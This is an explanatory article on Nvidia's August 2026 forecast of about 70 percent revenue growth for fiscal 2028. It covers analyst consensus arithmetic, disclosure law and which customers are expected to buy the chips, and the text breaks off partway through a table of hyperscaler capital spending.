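# Nvidia's August 2026 forecast of 70 percent revenue growth

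## What Nvidia announced in August 2026

On 26 August 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of chips for artificial intelligence, forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, gave the figure on a conference call about quarterly results. Analysts had expected 44 percent. Nvidia normally forecasts one quarter at a time, and Fortune (2026) called the full-year outlook "a rare move".

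Jensen Huang, Nvidia's cofounder and then its chief executive, put it more strongly, telling the analysts that Nvidia had "never guided to a year in advance", though it had done so in 2011. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, and the trade publication CFO Dive also mistakenly reported the forecast as a first. On 6 September 2011, Nvidia forecast revenue of $4.7 billion to $5 billion for fiscal 2013, which would not begin until the end of January 2012, eWeek reported at the time. Analysts had expected $4.45 billion. The shares jumped more than 11 percent, according to Khanzode, in *Nvidia up on outlook, analysts skeptical*, though the analyst Daniel Berenhaum of MKM Partners doubted that a company so exposed to consumer spending could predict demand 18 months out. His doubt was justified, as NVIDIA (2013) reported revenue of $4.28 billion, 9 percent below the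 bottom of the range.

In a milder case in February 2019, NVIDIA (2019) said it expected revenue "flat to down slightly" for fiscal 2020, which had just begun. Revenue fell 7 percent, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NVIDIA's FY2019/20 net income declines 14% y/y to USD3.6 billion*. These precedents reflect poorly on Nvidia's forecasting, but the company was far smaller then. In the summer of 2026, it took in about as much revenue every four days as it had in all of fiscal 2013.

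### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia designs processors and pays other companies to manufacture them. Its best-known product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first built to draw images in video games. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, and training or running an AI model consists largely of such calculations.

The GPU is now one part of a larger package. On the August call, Kress listed the parts of Vera Rubin, the generation of equipment Nvidia had begun shipping that month: the Rubin GPU, a general-purpose processor called Vera, the NVLink connections that join chips inside a rack (a cabinet of processors wired to work as one machine), the InfiniBand or Ethernet networking that joins racks to each other, and a separate chip from the Groq partnership for very fast responses. Nvidia designs the whole rack and supplies the software. Many customers would rather buy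 the complete system than assemble one, which is a large part of Huang's explanation for the company's growth.

Almost all of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter, out of a total of $96.2 billion. The remaining $7.2 billion came from what the company calls edge computing, which includes PCs, workstations, robots and cars. Of the data center revenue, $48.7 billion came from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud and internet companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The other $40.3 billion came from a category Nvidia calls ACIE, for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise customers. It includes the neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI computing.

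Investors often treat Nvidia as a bellwether for the AI industry, as CFO Dive noted. They do so because most companies that build or run large AI models use its equipment, including companies that compete with each other. Nvidia's revenue therefore combines spending that would otherwise have to be added up from dozens of companies' accounts, many of them private. It leaves out what Google, Amazon and others spend on chips of their own design, and in *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, Morningstar expects the big technology companies to keep looking for alternatives. Revenue also rises when Nvidia raises its prices, even if customers get no more computing.

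### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026. Fiscal 2027 ends on 31 January 2027, and fiscal 2028 runs from 1 February 2027 to 30 January 2028.

Eleven of the twelve months in the forecast therefore fall in calendar 2027. Readers who take "2028" in Axios' headline, *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028*, to mean the calendar year will place the growth a year too late. Morningstar wrote of growth "in 2027", which is much closer. The difference matters when comparing the forecast with other companies' spending plans, because the large cloud companies mostly budget by calendar year.

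NVIDIA (2026) noted in the quarterly report it filed on the day of the call that fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks instead of the usual 52, with the extra week in the final quarter. The forecast therefore compares a 52-week year with a 53-week one, so for total revenue to grow by 70 percent, average weekly revenue has to grow by about 73 percent.

### The July quarter, and how guidance works

Companies listed in the United States report their results every three months. Nvidia publishes a press release and a written commentary by its finance chief after the stock market closes, and usually files its full quarterly report, the Form 10-Q, on the same day. It then holds a call that anyone can listen to by webcast, but only financial analysts and institutional investors may ask questions (NVIDIA, 2025). On 26 August, Nvidia filed the report at 4:36 p.m. Eastern time and began the call at 5 p.m.

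The results in the release from NVIDIA (2026) were these:

| Quarter ended 26 July 2026 | Figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $96.2 billion | up 106 percent on a year earlier |
| Data center revenue | $89.0 billion | up 117 percent on a year earlier |
| Gross margin | 75.0 percent | up 2.6 percentage points on a year earlier |
| Guidance for the next quarter's revenue | $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent | up 12 percent on the July quarter, at the midpoint |

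Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. Nvidia spent $24.1 billion making products it sold for $96.2 billion, so it kept 75 cents of each dollar of revenue before paying for research, administration and tax. That margin is very high for a hardware company and reflects how much more customers will pay for the equipment than it costs to make.

Guidance is a company's own public forecast. Nvidia usually forecasts the next quarter and gives a range. The $108 billion in the table is the midpoint of a range from $105.8 billion to $110.2 billion. Nvidia also states that it assumes it will sell no data center processors to China.

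Analysts also publish forecasts, which data companies average into a consensus estimate. Investors tend to judge results against that average more than against the previous year. According to Curdie (2026), in *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA:NASDAQ)*, Nvidia had guided to $91 billion for the July quarter, and 41 analysts expected $92.07 billion on average. The analysts had already assumed that Nvidia would beat its own guidance, and its revenue still exceeded their average by more than $4 billion. The consensus differs a little between compilers, depending on whose forecasts they include. Axios, using S&P Capital IQ, had $92.1 billion, and Fortune had $92.2 billion.

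The 70 percent forecast is less specific, with no range or dollar figure. Nvidia left it out of the press release and the finance chief's written commentary, where the revenue outlook stops at the October quarter. Investors first heard it when Kress spoke. The share price had slipped after the written results, but rose after her remarks.

### "Growth doubling"

Kress gave the forecast three times in her prepared remarks. According to FactSet's transcript, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she first said that Nvidia expected "to grow revenue by approximately 70% in fiscal 2028" and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". She later repeated the figure, again giving limited supply as the reason. In the formal outlook, she called it "our preliminary expectation" and added that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028. "Supply-constrained" means that the limit is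 how much Nvidia and its suppliers can make and deliver. The 70 percent figure is therefore an estimate of output, and it assumes that customers will buy everything.

Huang sounded surer than Kress, who gave the figure as a preliminary expectation. He told the analysts that "our supply allows us to confidently deliver 70%", and later said that Nvidia had supply for more than 70 percent, "but about 70%". Kress was reading prepared remarks and Huang was answering questions, so her wording is probably the better guide to what the company meant to commit to.

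She also said, "Customers' forecasts point to our growth doubling next year," which caused the most confusion. Taken literally, this means that the growth rate will double, but most people understood it to mean that revenue would double, which is a much smaller claim. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, and the analysts' estimates that Gerut cited imply roughly $400 billion for fiscal 2027, or growth of about 85 percent. Doubling that rate to 170 percent would bring revenue to nearly $1.1 trillion, while doubling revenue would bring it to about $800 billion.

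Growth can also be measured in dollars. Nvidia would add about $184 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027. If that increase doubled to $368 billion the next year, fiscal 2028 revenue would be around $770 billion, up 92 percent. Kress may have meant only that the dollar increase would double, which would nearly double revenue because the company was already growing so fast.

The rest of the call supports a figure near 100 percent. In the first question, Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked about the difference between the 70 percent and "the 100% demand growth". Ben Reitzes of Melius Research and James Schneider of Goldman Sachs also used the 100 percent figure, and neither Kress nor Huang corrected any of them. It is also hard to see where the $1.1 trillion implied by the literal reading would come from. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion in calendar 2027 on all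 their long-lived assets, including buildings and other companies' chips, and hyperscalers make up only a little over half of Nvidia's data center sales.

Nobody at Nvidia said that demand would grow by 100 percent in fiscal 2028, although Gerut attributed a 100 percent figure for demand to the company. Huang used the figure for the current year and for ACIE, the non-hyperscale half of the data center business, which he said was "growing 100% a year". When Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked what the forecast would have been without the supply limit, Huang replied that it "would be a lot higher", that Nvidia had grown 100 percent "this year", and that the unconstrained figure was "significant", but he gave no number for the year ahead.

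Axios reported that Nvidia could double its revenue if supply allowed, and Martin (2026) repeated that interpretation in November in *Nvidia Boosts Next Year’s Revenue Forecast As Board Rules Out Huang’s Return*. The interpretation is fair, but it rests on one ambiguous sentence about customers' forecasts, which do not oblige them to buy anything.

### Why Nvidia spoke a year ahead

Moore also asked Huang why the company was now willing to forecast a full year. Part of the answer was that Nvidia can see further ahead than it used to. Customers must now secure land, electrical power and a building shell before they can install chips, often two or three years in advance. Nvidia has become involved in those arrangements, so it learns early what customers plan to build. Kress said that Nvidia's existing commitments to buy from its suppliers also gave it confidence in the growth figure.

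Huang also said that customers, shareholders and suppliers were all committing large resources and that Nvidia "wanted to make sure that everybody has the same set of information". Near the end of the call, he said that what he was telling the analysts about next year's needs matched what he had told the supply chain. So suppliers already had a version of the forecast, while shareholders did not. Memory makers and other suppliers needed some idea of next year's volumes to plan their factories.

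US law restricts this kind of unequal disclosure through Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, though the rule covers less than one might expect. It applies to material information that is not yet public, meaning information a reasonable investor would care about. If a company or its senior officials give this information to people such as brokers, fund managers, or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must also give it to the public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was unintentional.

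Regulation FD generally doesn't cover ordinary business conversations with suppliers and customers. Nvidia could tell a memory maker how many chips it would need in 2027 without announcing it publicly. But the rule would have barred a private hint to a favored analyst or fund. This gives a company in Nvidia's position a practical motive to publish, though Huang did not cite the rule as a reason for speaking. He was due to speak at a Goldman Sachs investor conference on 10 September, and once the 70 percent figure was public he could discuss it there freely. A webcast call is an accepted way to publish such a figure, and Nvidia's quarterly report lists its calls among the channels investors should follow.

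Gerut's article gave a less neutral explanation in its headline, that Nvidia meant the forecast to silence critics who saw an AI bubble or objected to the company financing its own customers. Kress did answer the financing critics on the same call. A strong forecast was obviously convenient that evening, which is compatible with everything Huang said about information.

Companies would make few forecasts if every miss could lead to a damages claim, so in 1995 Congress created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, in Section 27A of the Securities Act and Section 21E of the Securities Exchange Act. In a private lawsuit, a company is generally protected if it labels a statement as forward-looking and includes meaningful warnings about what could make the result differ. If the warnings are missing or inadequate, the investor who sues must still prove that the speaker actually knew the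 forecast was false. For spoken forecasts, the company can give a short warning aloud and refer listeners to a written document for the details.

That is why Toshiya Hari, Nvidia's head of investor relations, opened the call by saying that the company might make forward-looking statements and that actual results "may differ materially". He referred listeners to the earnings release and Nvidia's regulatory filings for the risks. The release lists, among others, Nvidia's reliance on outside manufacturers, competition, and changes in law.

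The protection does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from bringing its own cases, and it covers predictions but not statements of present fact. Kress's "preliminary expectation" is a prediction. Huang's remark that "at this moment, we have supply for 70%" is at least partly a claim about Nvidia's supply in August, so a court might treat it differently if it proved untrue.

The safe harbor also does not require a company to update its forecasts. Hari said on the call that Nvidia assumed no obligation to update its statements except where the law required it. Martin reported that Nvidia still raised this forecast to about 75 percent in November.

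## How the 70 percent compares with the 44 percent analysts expected

The dollar difference between 70 percent and 44 percent growth depends on Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. That revenue has to be estimated, because Nvidia gave no starting figure and the year was only half over when Kress spoke. News reports used different estimates, so their figures for fiscal 2028 revenue ranged from $673 billion to $700 billion.

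### From percentages to dollars

Gerut reported that analysts expected revenue of roughly $570 billion for fiscal 2028 before the call. If that was growth of 44 percent, they expected about $396 billion for fiscal 2027 ($570 billion ÷ 1.44). Growth of 70 percent from the same base gives $673 billion ($396 billion × 1.70), the figure Vance (2026) published the next day in *Nvidia projects $673 billion in sales as AI demand widens*. The $103 billion difference between the two fiscal 2028 figures is more than Nvidia's revenue for the July quarter.

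The $396 billion base was already out of date. *Nvidia forecasts 70% sales growth next year* (Rooprai, Cherney and Sophia, Reuters) gives average analyst estimates from LSEG, a financial data provider, of $92.2 billion for the July quarter and $104.2 billion for the October quarter. Nvidia beat the first estimate by about $4 billion, and its guidance was $3.8 billion above the second. Adding both amounts to the base gives about $404 billion.

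This is almost exactly what analysts expected just after the call, when their forecast for fiscal 2027 was $403.5 billion, according to *2028财年冲刺10000亿美元收入*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At first, they seem to have added the new numbers without changing their estimate for the January quarter. Growth of 70 percent on that base gives $686 billion.

At 70 percent growth, Gerut's range of $690 billion to $700 billion implies revenue of $406 billion to $412 billion in the fiscal year ending in January. Nvidia had reported $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion for the first two quarters of that year and guided to $108 billion for the third, a total of $285.8 billion. Revenue in the January quarter would therefore have to be $120 billion to $126 billion, 11 to 17 percent more than the guidance for the October quarter. That was a reasonable assumption in August, since the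 guidance for the October quarter was 12 percent above the previous quarter's revenue.

| Fiscal 2027 revenue assumed | Fiscal 2028 at 44 percent | Fiscal 2028 at 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $396 billion (analysts before the call) | $570 billion | $673 billion |
| $403.5 billion (analysts just after it) | $581 billion | $686 billion |
| $412 billion (top of Gerut's range) | $593 billion | $700 billion |

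The middle figure of $686 billion is $116 billion above what analysts had expected. The higher growth rate accounts for $103 billion of the difference, and the higher base accounts for the other $13 billion.

### The growth needed each quarter

Annual growth rates can be misleading for a company growing this fast, because some of the growth happens before the year begins. Analysts' estimates before the call implied revenue of about $118 billion for the January quarter of 2027. If quarterly revenue had then stayed flat, fiscal 2028 revenue would have been $472 billion, 19 percent more than the $396 billion expected for fiscal 2027. Nearly half of the 44 percent growth analysts expected therefore required no increase in quarterly revenue after January 2027.

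A steady quarterly rate gives a fairer comparison. Let Q4 be revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, and let g be one plus the growth rate per quarter. The next four quarters bring in Q4 × g, Q4 × g², and so on, so the year's revenue is:

Q4 × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴)

For the analysts' forecast, the terms in brackets must add up to $570 billion ÷ $118 billion, or 4.83, which makes g about 1.08, or growth of 8 percent a quarter. For Nvidia's forecast on the $403.5 billion base, the January quarter is again about $118 billion, but the year's revenue is $686 billion. The terms must then add up to 5.83, which makes g about 1.16. With Gerut's higher bases, the quarterly growth rate falls to between 14 and 15 percent, because more of the growth comes before the year starts. Nvidia's forecast therefore requires growth of about 15 percent a quarter, roughly twice what the analysts had assumed.

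Even so, growth of 15 percent a quarter would be a slowdown. Nvidia reported 20 percent growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and revenue then grew another 20 percent in the April quarter and 18 percent in the July quarter. The analysts had expected growth to fall by more than half from that pace. At 15 percent a quarter, Nvidia would take in about $210 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2028, compared with $159 billion at the rate the analysts expected.

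Actual growth will be more uneven than this. Kress told the analysts that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028 and that supply of Vera Rubin would grow over time.

The 53rd week also affects the starting point, because it makes the January quarter 14 weeks long, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the April quarter. Nvidia sells nearly everything it can make, so the extra week should bring in close to a full week's revenue. Scaling the $118 billion down to 13 weeks gives a little over $109 billion, which raises the required quarterly growth to 11 percent for the analysts' forecast and 19 percent for Nvidia's. The gap between them stays at about eight percentage points.

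The extra week also makes the January quarter look stronger than it is. In November, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for that quarter, 12 percent more than the $115.8 billion of the October quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the forecast includes the additional week. Per week, revenue would rise only about 4 percent, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

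### How a consensus is made

Most of the analysts whose published forecasts make up the 44 percent work for investment banks and brokers, and some for independent research firms such as Morningstar. Each keeps a spreadsheet model of Nvidia's business, usually with separate lines for the main product groups, and updates it when the company reports. Analysts at investment funds build similar models but keep them private, so the consensus leaves out the forecasts of many people who decide whether to buy the shares.

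Before averaging analysts' estimates, data companies check that the estimates use the same accounting basis and exclude any that are too old. A simple average gives every analyst equal weight, regardless of their record, and doesn't show how much they disagree.

LSEG and FactSet are two of the main compilers. A third, Visible Alpha, belongs to S&P Global and collects the detail inside analysts' models as well as their totals. Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, used that detail to report that July-quarter revenue from hyperscalers beat the consensus by 11.7 percent while revenue from ACIE missed it by 4.1 percent. During the quarter, NVIDIA moved one company from ACIE to the hyperscale category because that company's business model had changed. Analysts could hardly have included this move in their models, and it may explain part of the beat and part of the miss. The miss therefore doesn't necessarily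 mean that demand outside the hyperscalers disappointed.

The three compilers of analysts' estimates gave nearly the same growth rate for fiscal 2028. Visible Alpha had 44 percent, according to Kyal. Rooprai and colleagues also reported 44 percent, which Vance attributes to LSEG, while 赵 gave FactSet's figure as about 45 percent. Compilers have different contributors and discard old estimates at different times. The growth rate also depends on the estimate for fiscal 2027. Revenue of $570 billion is 44 percent more than $396 billion and 45 percent more than $393 billion, so a difference of less than 1 percent in the fiscal 2027 estimate can change the growth rate by a percentage point.

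Their estimates for the October quarter were similarly close: $104.2 billion from LSEG, $105 billion from FactSet and $105.4 billion from Visible Alpha. Nvidia's forecasts of $108 billion for that quarter and 70 percent growth were above analysts' expectations whichever firm's estimates are used.

Investors also talk about a "whisper number", an unofficial estimate of what fund managers and traders expect. A company can beat the published consensus and still disappoint investors who privately expected more. Nobody compiles whisper numbers systematically. Gerut put the range for October-quarter guidance at $105 billion to $108 billion, which would mean that Nvidia only matched the top of it. Dan Ives, a partner at Yorkville Ives, told Fortune (2026) that the same guidance was "well ahead of whisper numbers". Both accounts came out within a day of the call. The whisper number is too imprecise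 to be much use for judging the forecast.

### Why the estimates were low

Nvidia had given analysts no annual guidance for fiscal 2028, and analysts rarely stray far from guidance when they have it. The last two quarters are a small sample, but the pattern in them is clear:

| Quarter | Midpoint of guidance | Consensus before results | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $92.2 billion | $96.2 billion |
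| October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $109.3 billion | $115.8 billion |

The October consensus comes from EconoTimes' *Nvidia's $109.3 Billion Revenue Estimate Tops Forecast Midpoint* (2026), published the day before the results. Both times, analysts forecast revenue about 1 percent above the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance, and actual revenue was 6 or 7 percent above it. Analysts knew Nvidia tended to beat its guidance, and Morningstar wrote of its consistent "beat-and-raises", but their consensus included only a small part of the likely beat.

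This caution is understandable because analysts don't see the orders and production schedule that management sees. An analyst also attracts less attention for being wrong along with everyone else than for being wrong alone.

Accounting research describes the same habit. *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets* (Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki, 2006) found that analysts quickly changed their forecasts after companies issued earnings guidance, and that their final forecasts were more likely to be ones the company could meet or beat when it had given guidance. Forecasts made long in advance tend instead to be too high, and *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) examined how analysts lower them as the results approach.

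These studies concern profits, not revenue, so they apply only loosely here. Still, they make the low estimates for fiscal 2028 more surprising, because they suggest that analysts tend to be cautious about the next quarter but, if anything, too optimistic a year ahead.

Analysts expected less growth partly because they underestimated how much Nvidia's customers would spend. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, while Morningstar thought the market had been expecting $1.0 trillion, "and perhaps less". An analyst who starts with a customer budget that is nearly a quarter too small will underestimate Nvidia's revenue, even if the rest of the model is right.

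Price increases are another possible reason. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein said on the call that he assumed some of the increase in revenue came from pricing. According to Gerut, Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial had written before the results that Nvidia was raising prices by about 15 percent to cover the cost of memory. If analysts had left such an increase out of their models entirely, and if it applied to everything Nvidia sells, adding it would raise their $570 billion to about $656 billion and account for about three-quarters of the gap with $686 billion. The true share must be smaller, because Birmingham's note shows that at least some people in the market already knew about the increases.

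### Huang's trillion dollars

Analysts had some information about fiscal 2028 before August, because Huang had twice announced totals for expected sales of Nvidia's newest chips. S&P Global (2025) reported that in October 2025 he spoke of $500 billion of cumulative demand for Blackwell, the generation then on sale, and its successor, Rubin. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, a research note on the same announcement, took the total to cover calendar 2025 and 2026. Fortune (2025), reporting on Nvidia's November call, described the total as spending "over the next 14 months", which would exclude what Nvidia had already shipped in 2025.

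At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Huang raised the total he expected to "at least" $1 trillion and extended it by a year, through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The next day, he told reporters that the total was likely to be larger. The $1 trillion excluded networking chips and the new processors based on Groq's technology, according to Nellis and Cherney's *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion* (2026). Stocktwits' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says $1 Trillion In Blackwell And Rubin Sales* quotes Huang as having "high confidence visibility" of the total with 21 months to go.

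Subtracting the $500 billion Nvidia expected through 2026 from the $1 trillion it expected through 2027 leaves $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin for 2027 alone. Edge computing, at the July quarter's rate, would add about $29 billion a year, for a total of $529 billion. A further $41 billion from networking and the Groq-based processors would raise that to $570 billion. Analysts may not have done this calculation, but their consensus was close to what Huang's statements seemed to imply.

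The weakness is that the first total, $500 billion, had turned out to be too low. Morningstar had used it to estimate Nvidia's data center revenue for fiscal 2027 at about $300 billion, already above FactSet's estimates at the time. By August 2026, analysts expected total revenue of about $396 billion for that year. Subtracting about $28 billion for edge computing leaves $368 billion for data centers, 23 percent more than Morningstar's estimate.

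An analyst who assumed the trillion was too low by the same proportion could have raised the $500 billion for 2027 to about $613 billion. Edge computing brings that to $642 billion, or growth of 62 percent, before adding anything for networking. So analysts could have come much closer to 70 percent using only public information, but they would have had to assume that Nvidia would exceed Huang's totals by a wide margin.

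Little in the March statement required that reading. It gave no yearly breakdown, and expected orders are not yet revenue. If the $1 trillion had covered everything Nvidia sold, subtracting the $216 billion of fiscal 2026 and the $396 billion expected for fiscal 2027 would have left $388 billion for fiscal 2028, slightly less than the year before.

The excluded products also make the total hard to compare with the August forecast. Rasgon estimated on the call that 70 percent growth would add about $200 billion to the earlier outlook of $1 trillion over three years. If fiscal 2028 revenue is $686 billion, the three fiscal years total about $1,305 billion. Subtracting $86 billion for three years of edge computing leaves $1,219 billion, close to the $1,200 billion implied by Rasgon's estimate.

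But that sum counts all the networking revenue, which Nellis and Cherney reported that Huang had left out. It also includes January 2028, which falls outside "through 2027" and would add about $70 billion at the pace the forecast requires. Without that month, the excess over $1 trillion is about $150 billion. If networking, Groq-based processors and the last sales of older chips brought in that much over three years, the August forecast would not raise what Nvidia expected from Blackwell and Rubin. The real increase is probably between zero and Rasgon's $200 billion, and Huang did not settle the question when Rasgon asked which products accounted for it.

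### How the estimates moved afterwards

The forecast made estimates for later years look odd. On the day of the call, FactSet's consensus for fiscal 2029 revenue was under $750 billion. That meant growth of up to 32 percent from the $570 billion analysts had expected for fiscal 2028, but at most 9 percent from the $686 billion implied by Nvidia's forecast. Simon Leopold of Raymond James wrote that revenue of $1 trillion in fiscal 2029 seemed possible, which would require growth of about 46 percent after a year of 70 percent. James Schneider of Goldman Sachs thought Nvidia could exceed its fiscal 2028 forecast if it narrowed the gap between supply and demand.

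Analysts were more restrained about the quarter in progress. Before the call, LSEG's average estimate for October-quarter revenue was $104.2 billion. By 16 November, the consensus cited by EconoTimes was $109.3 billion. About three-quarters of that $5.1 billion rise only brought the estimate up to the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance. After eleven weeks of further news, including a forecast of 70 percent growth for the following year, analysts expected only $1.3 billion more than that midpoint.

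Nvidia then reported third-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion and forecast $130 billion for the January quarter. Together with the first two quarters, this puts fiscal 2027 revenue at about $424 billion, some $20 billion more than analysts had expected just after the August call. Growth of 70 percent from that base would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to $720 billion instead of $686 billion. Three days after the results, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reported that Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to about 75 percent.

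## Who is expected to buy the chips

The forecast assumes that customers will buy everything Nvidia can make. In the July quarter, hyperscalers spent $48.7 billion, 102 percent more than a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). Customers in ACIE, the category for all other data center customers, spent $40.3 billion, up 138 percent. Over that year, ACIE's share of data center revenue rose from about 41 percent to 45 percent. Total data center revenue rose to $107.6 billion in the October quarter. Analysts had expected $101.9 billion, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

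The two groups are less separate than they appear in the figures. Hyperscalers rent some of their computing from neoclouds, and frontier AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from both, so one lab's plans can lead both groups to order chips.

### Hyperscalers

Hyperscalers rent Nvidia's equipment to cloud customers and also use it to run their own products, such as search, advertising and AI assistants. On the August call, Kress said that Nvidia's equipment was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She added that the hyperscalers' revenue growth had sped up and their margins had widened as new capacity came online. The revenue and margin gains are weaker evidence, because the hyperscalers' results also depend on advertising, retail and ordinary software.

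Sales to hyperscalers grew 13 percent from the April quarter, about half the pace of ACIE. Futurum Research's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* (2026) still describes the growth as reassuring, because investors had worried that the largest customers would slow down. Kress expected faster growth starting in the January quarter, as more Vera Rubin equipment became available. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers put the new racks into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation had taken.

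Kress said that every major hyperscaler had placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin by August, but she gave no quantities. Some orders run over several quarters, and Nvidia had given certain investment-grade customers longer to pay for large purchases of this kind, which helped raise its average wait for payment to 60 days. Such orders are much firmer than a budget or a forecast, but Kress did not say how much of fiscal 2028 they covered.

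### Neoclouds, national projects and enterprises

Neoclouds' capacity is growing fastest. Kress expected them to end 2026 with 8 gigawatts, up from about 3 a year earlier. They rent this capacity to enterprises, start-ups and governments, and to hyperscalers that cannot build fast enough themselves.

When a neocloud buys chips to rent to Microsoft, Nvidia records an ACIE sale that still depends on Microsoft's budget. Nvidia does not publish how much of ACIE comes from such sales. They are an exception to the popular conclusion, drawn by Estrada (2026) in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from ...*, that Nvidia no longer depends only on four or five big technology budgets. That conclusion does hold for sales to a carmaker or a bank.

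Neoclouds' orders are also less firm than hyperscalers', because neoclouds lack large profits and usually borrow to buy equipment. Lenders typically want a long-term contract with a renter first. Nvidia has started to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum revenue so that they can borrow without such a contract.

Purchases by national projects, which Nvidia calls sovereign AI, more than tripled in a year and rose 35 percent from the April quarter. Most of these purchases go through regional neoclouds, so adding them to neocloud sales would count some sales twice. Kress said the projects use regional neoclouds because a country will give land and power to a local company in ways it would not for a foreign hyperscaler. NVIDIA (2026) listed partnerships in South Korea with SK Telecom, Naver and the investment firm Brookfield, and a national AI infrastructure project with the Japanese government.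 These are mostly announcements of intent, and Kress gave no dollar total for sovereign AI.

Enterprises that buy equipment for their own buildings account for a small share of Nvidia's revenue, even though the category's name includes them. Over twelve months, the automotive industry spent $8 billion on such equipment, and finance, manufacturing and health care together spent $7 billion. The combined $15 billion is about 5 percent of Nvidia's $303 billion in revenue over the same period. Enterprises also rent computing from cloud companies, so their total contribution is larger. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told CIO Dive that technology chiefs should prioritize getting measurable value from AI over acquiring more GPUs.

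AI start-ups are the remaining source of demand. Kress said that venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, against $265 billion in all of 2025, and that about 70 percent of such money goes to computing. That would be about $280 billion, compared with Nvidia's revenue of $178 billion for its first two fiscal quarters. But the companies will spend the money over several years, and some of it will go to rival chips and to the cloud companies' own costs. This demand also depends on investors' willingness to keep funding AI companies.

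### How much comes from the frontier labs

In August, Kress said that the AI labs Nvidia expected to support financially would contribute roughly a quarter of its business the following year. In November, she estimated that major frontier labs would supply about 15 percent of data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). The two statements may not cover exactly the same labs. If they roughly do, the labs account for about $59 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2027 and about $180 billion in fiscal 2028. The fiscal 2028 figure assumes 70 percent growth from the November base of $424 billion.

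The increase of about $120 billion would be about 40 percent of the growth Nvidia forecast. A few companies, most of them unprofitable when they last published accounts or briefed investors, would therefore account for a much larger share of Nvidia's growth than of its current sales. Huang presented this favorably in the August earnings release, saying that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" and that several were now expanding at once.

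### Checking the forecast against hyperscalers' budgets

Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, 62.5 percent more than the nearly $800 billion she expected for 2026. Comparing these budgets with Nvidia's sales gives a rough test of its forecast.

Hyperscalers accounted for 50.6 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, ACIE for 41.9 percent and edge computing for 7.5 percent. If those shares hold for the $403.5 billion that analysts expected for fiscal 2027 just after the call, about $204 billion would come from hyperscalers, $169 billion from ACIE and $30 billion from edge computing. The $204 billion would be about a quarter (25.5 percent) of the hyperscalers' $800 billion in capital expenditure. The rest pays for buildings, power equipment, other companies' chips and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

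Growth of 70 percent brings revenue to $686 billion. If edge computing stays at $30 billion, the share Nvidia needs from the hyperscalers depends on how fast ACIE grows:

| ACIE growth in fiscal 2028 | ACIE sales | Sales needed from hyperscalers | Share of their $1.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $338 billion | $318 billion | 24 percent |
| 70 percent | $287 billion | $368 billion | 28 percent |
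| 40 percent | $237 billion | $419 billion | 32 percent |

If ACIE keeps doubling each year, as Huang said it was doing, Nvidia can meet the forecast with a slightly smaller share of hyperscalers' spending than it has now. If ACIE's growth slows to 40 percent, Nvidia needs nearly a third of that spending. Some increase in its share is plausible, since Nvidia is selling more of what goes into each data center. By Huang's figures, its equipment rose from $18 billion of a $30 billion facility to $40 billion of a $60 billion one.

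The November figures are harder to meet, because 75 percent growth on $424 billion gives $742 billion. Unless the hyperscalers raise their spending too, the shares in the last column become 27, 31 and 36 percent.

These percentages are approximate. Nvidia's hyperscale category may include more than five companies, and some of the hyperscalers' money reaches Nvidia through the neoclouds they rent from.

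### What the hyperscalers have said themselves

The 2026 half of Kress's estimate agrees well with the companies' own budgets, which Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected through the year:

| Company | 2026 capital expenditure, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
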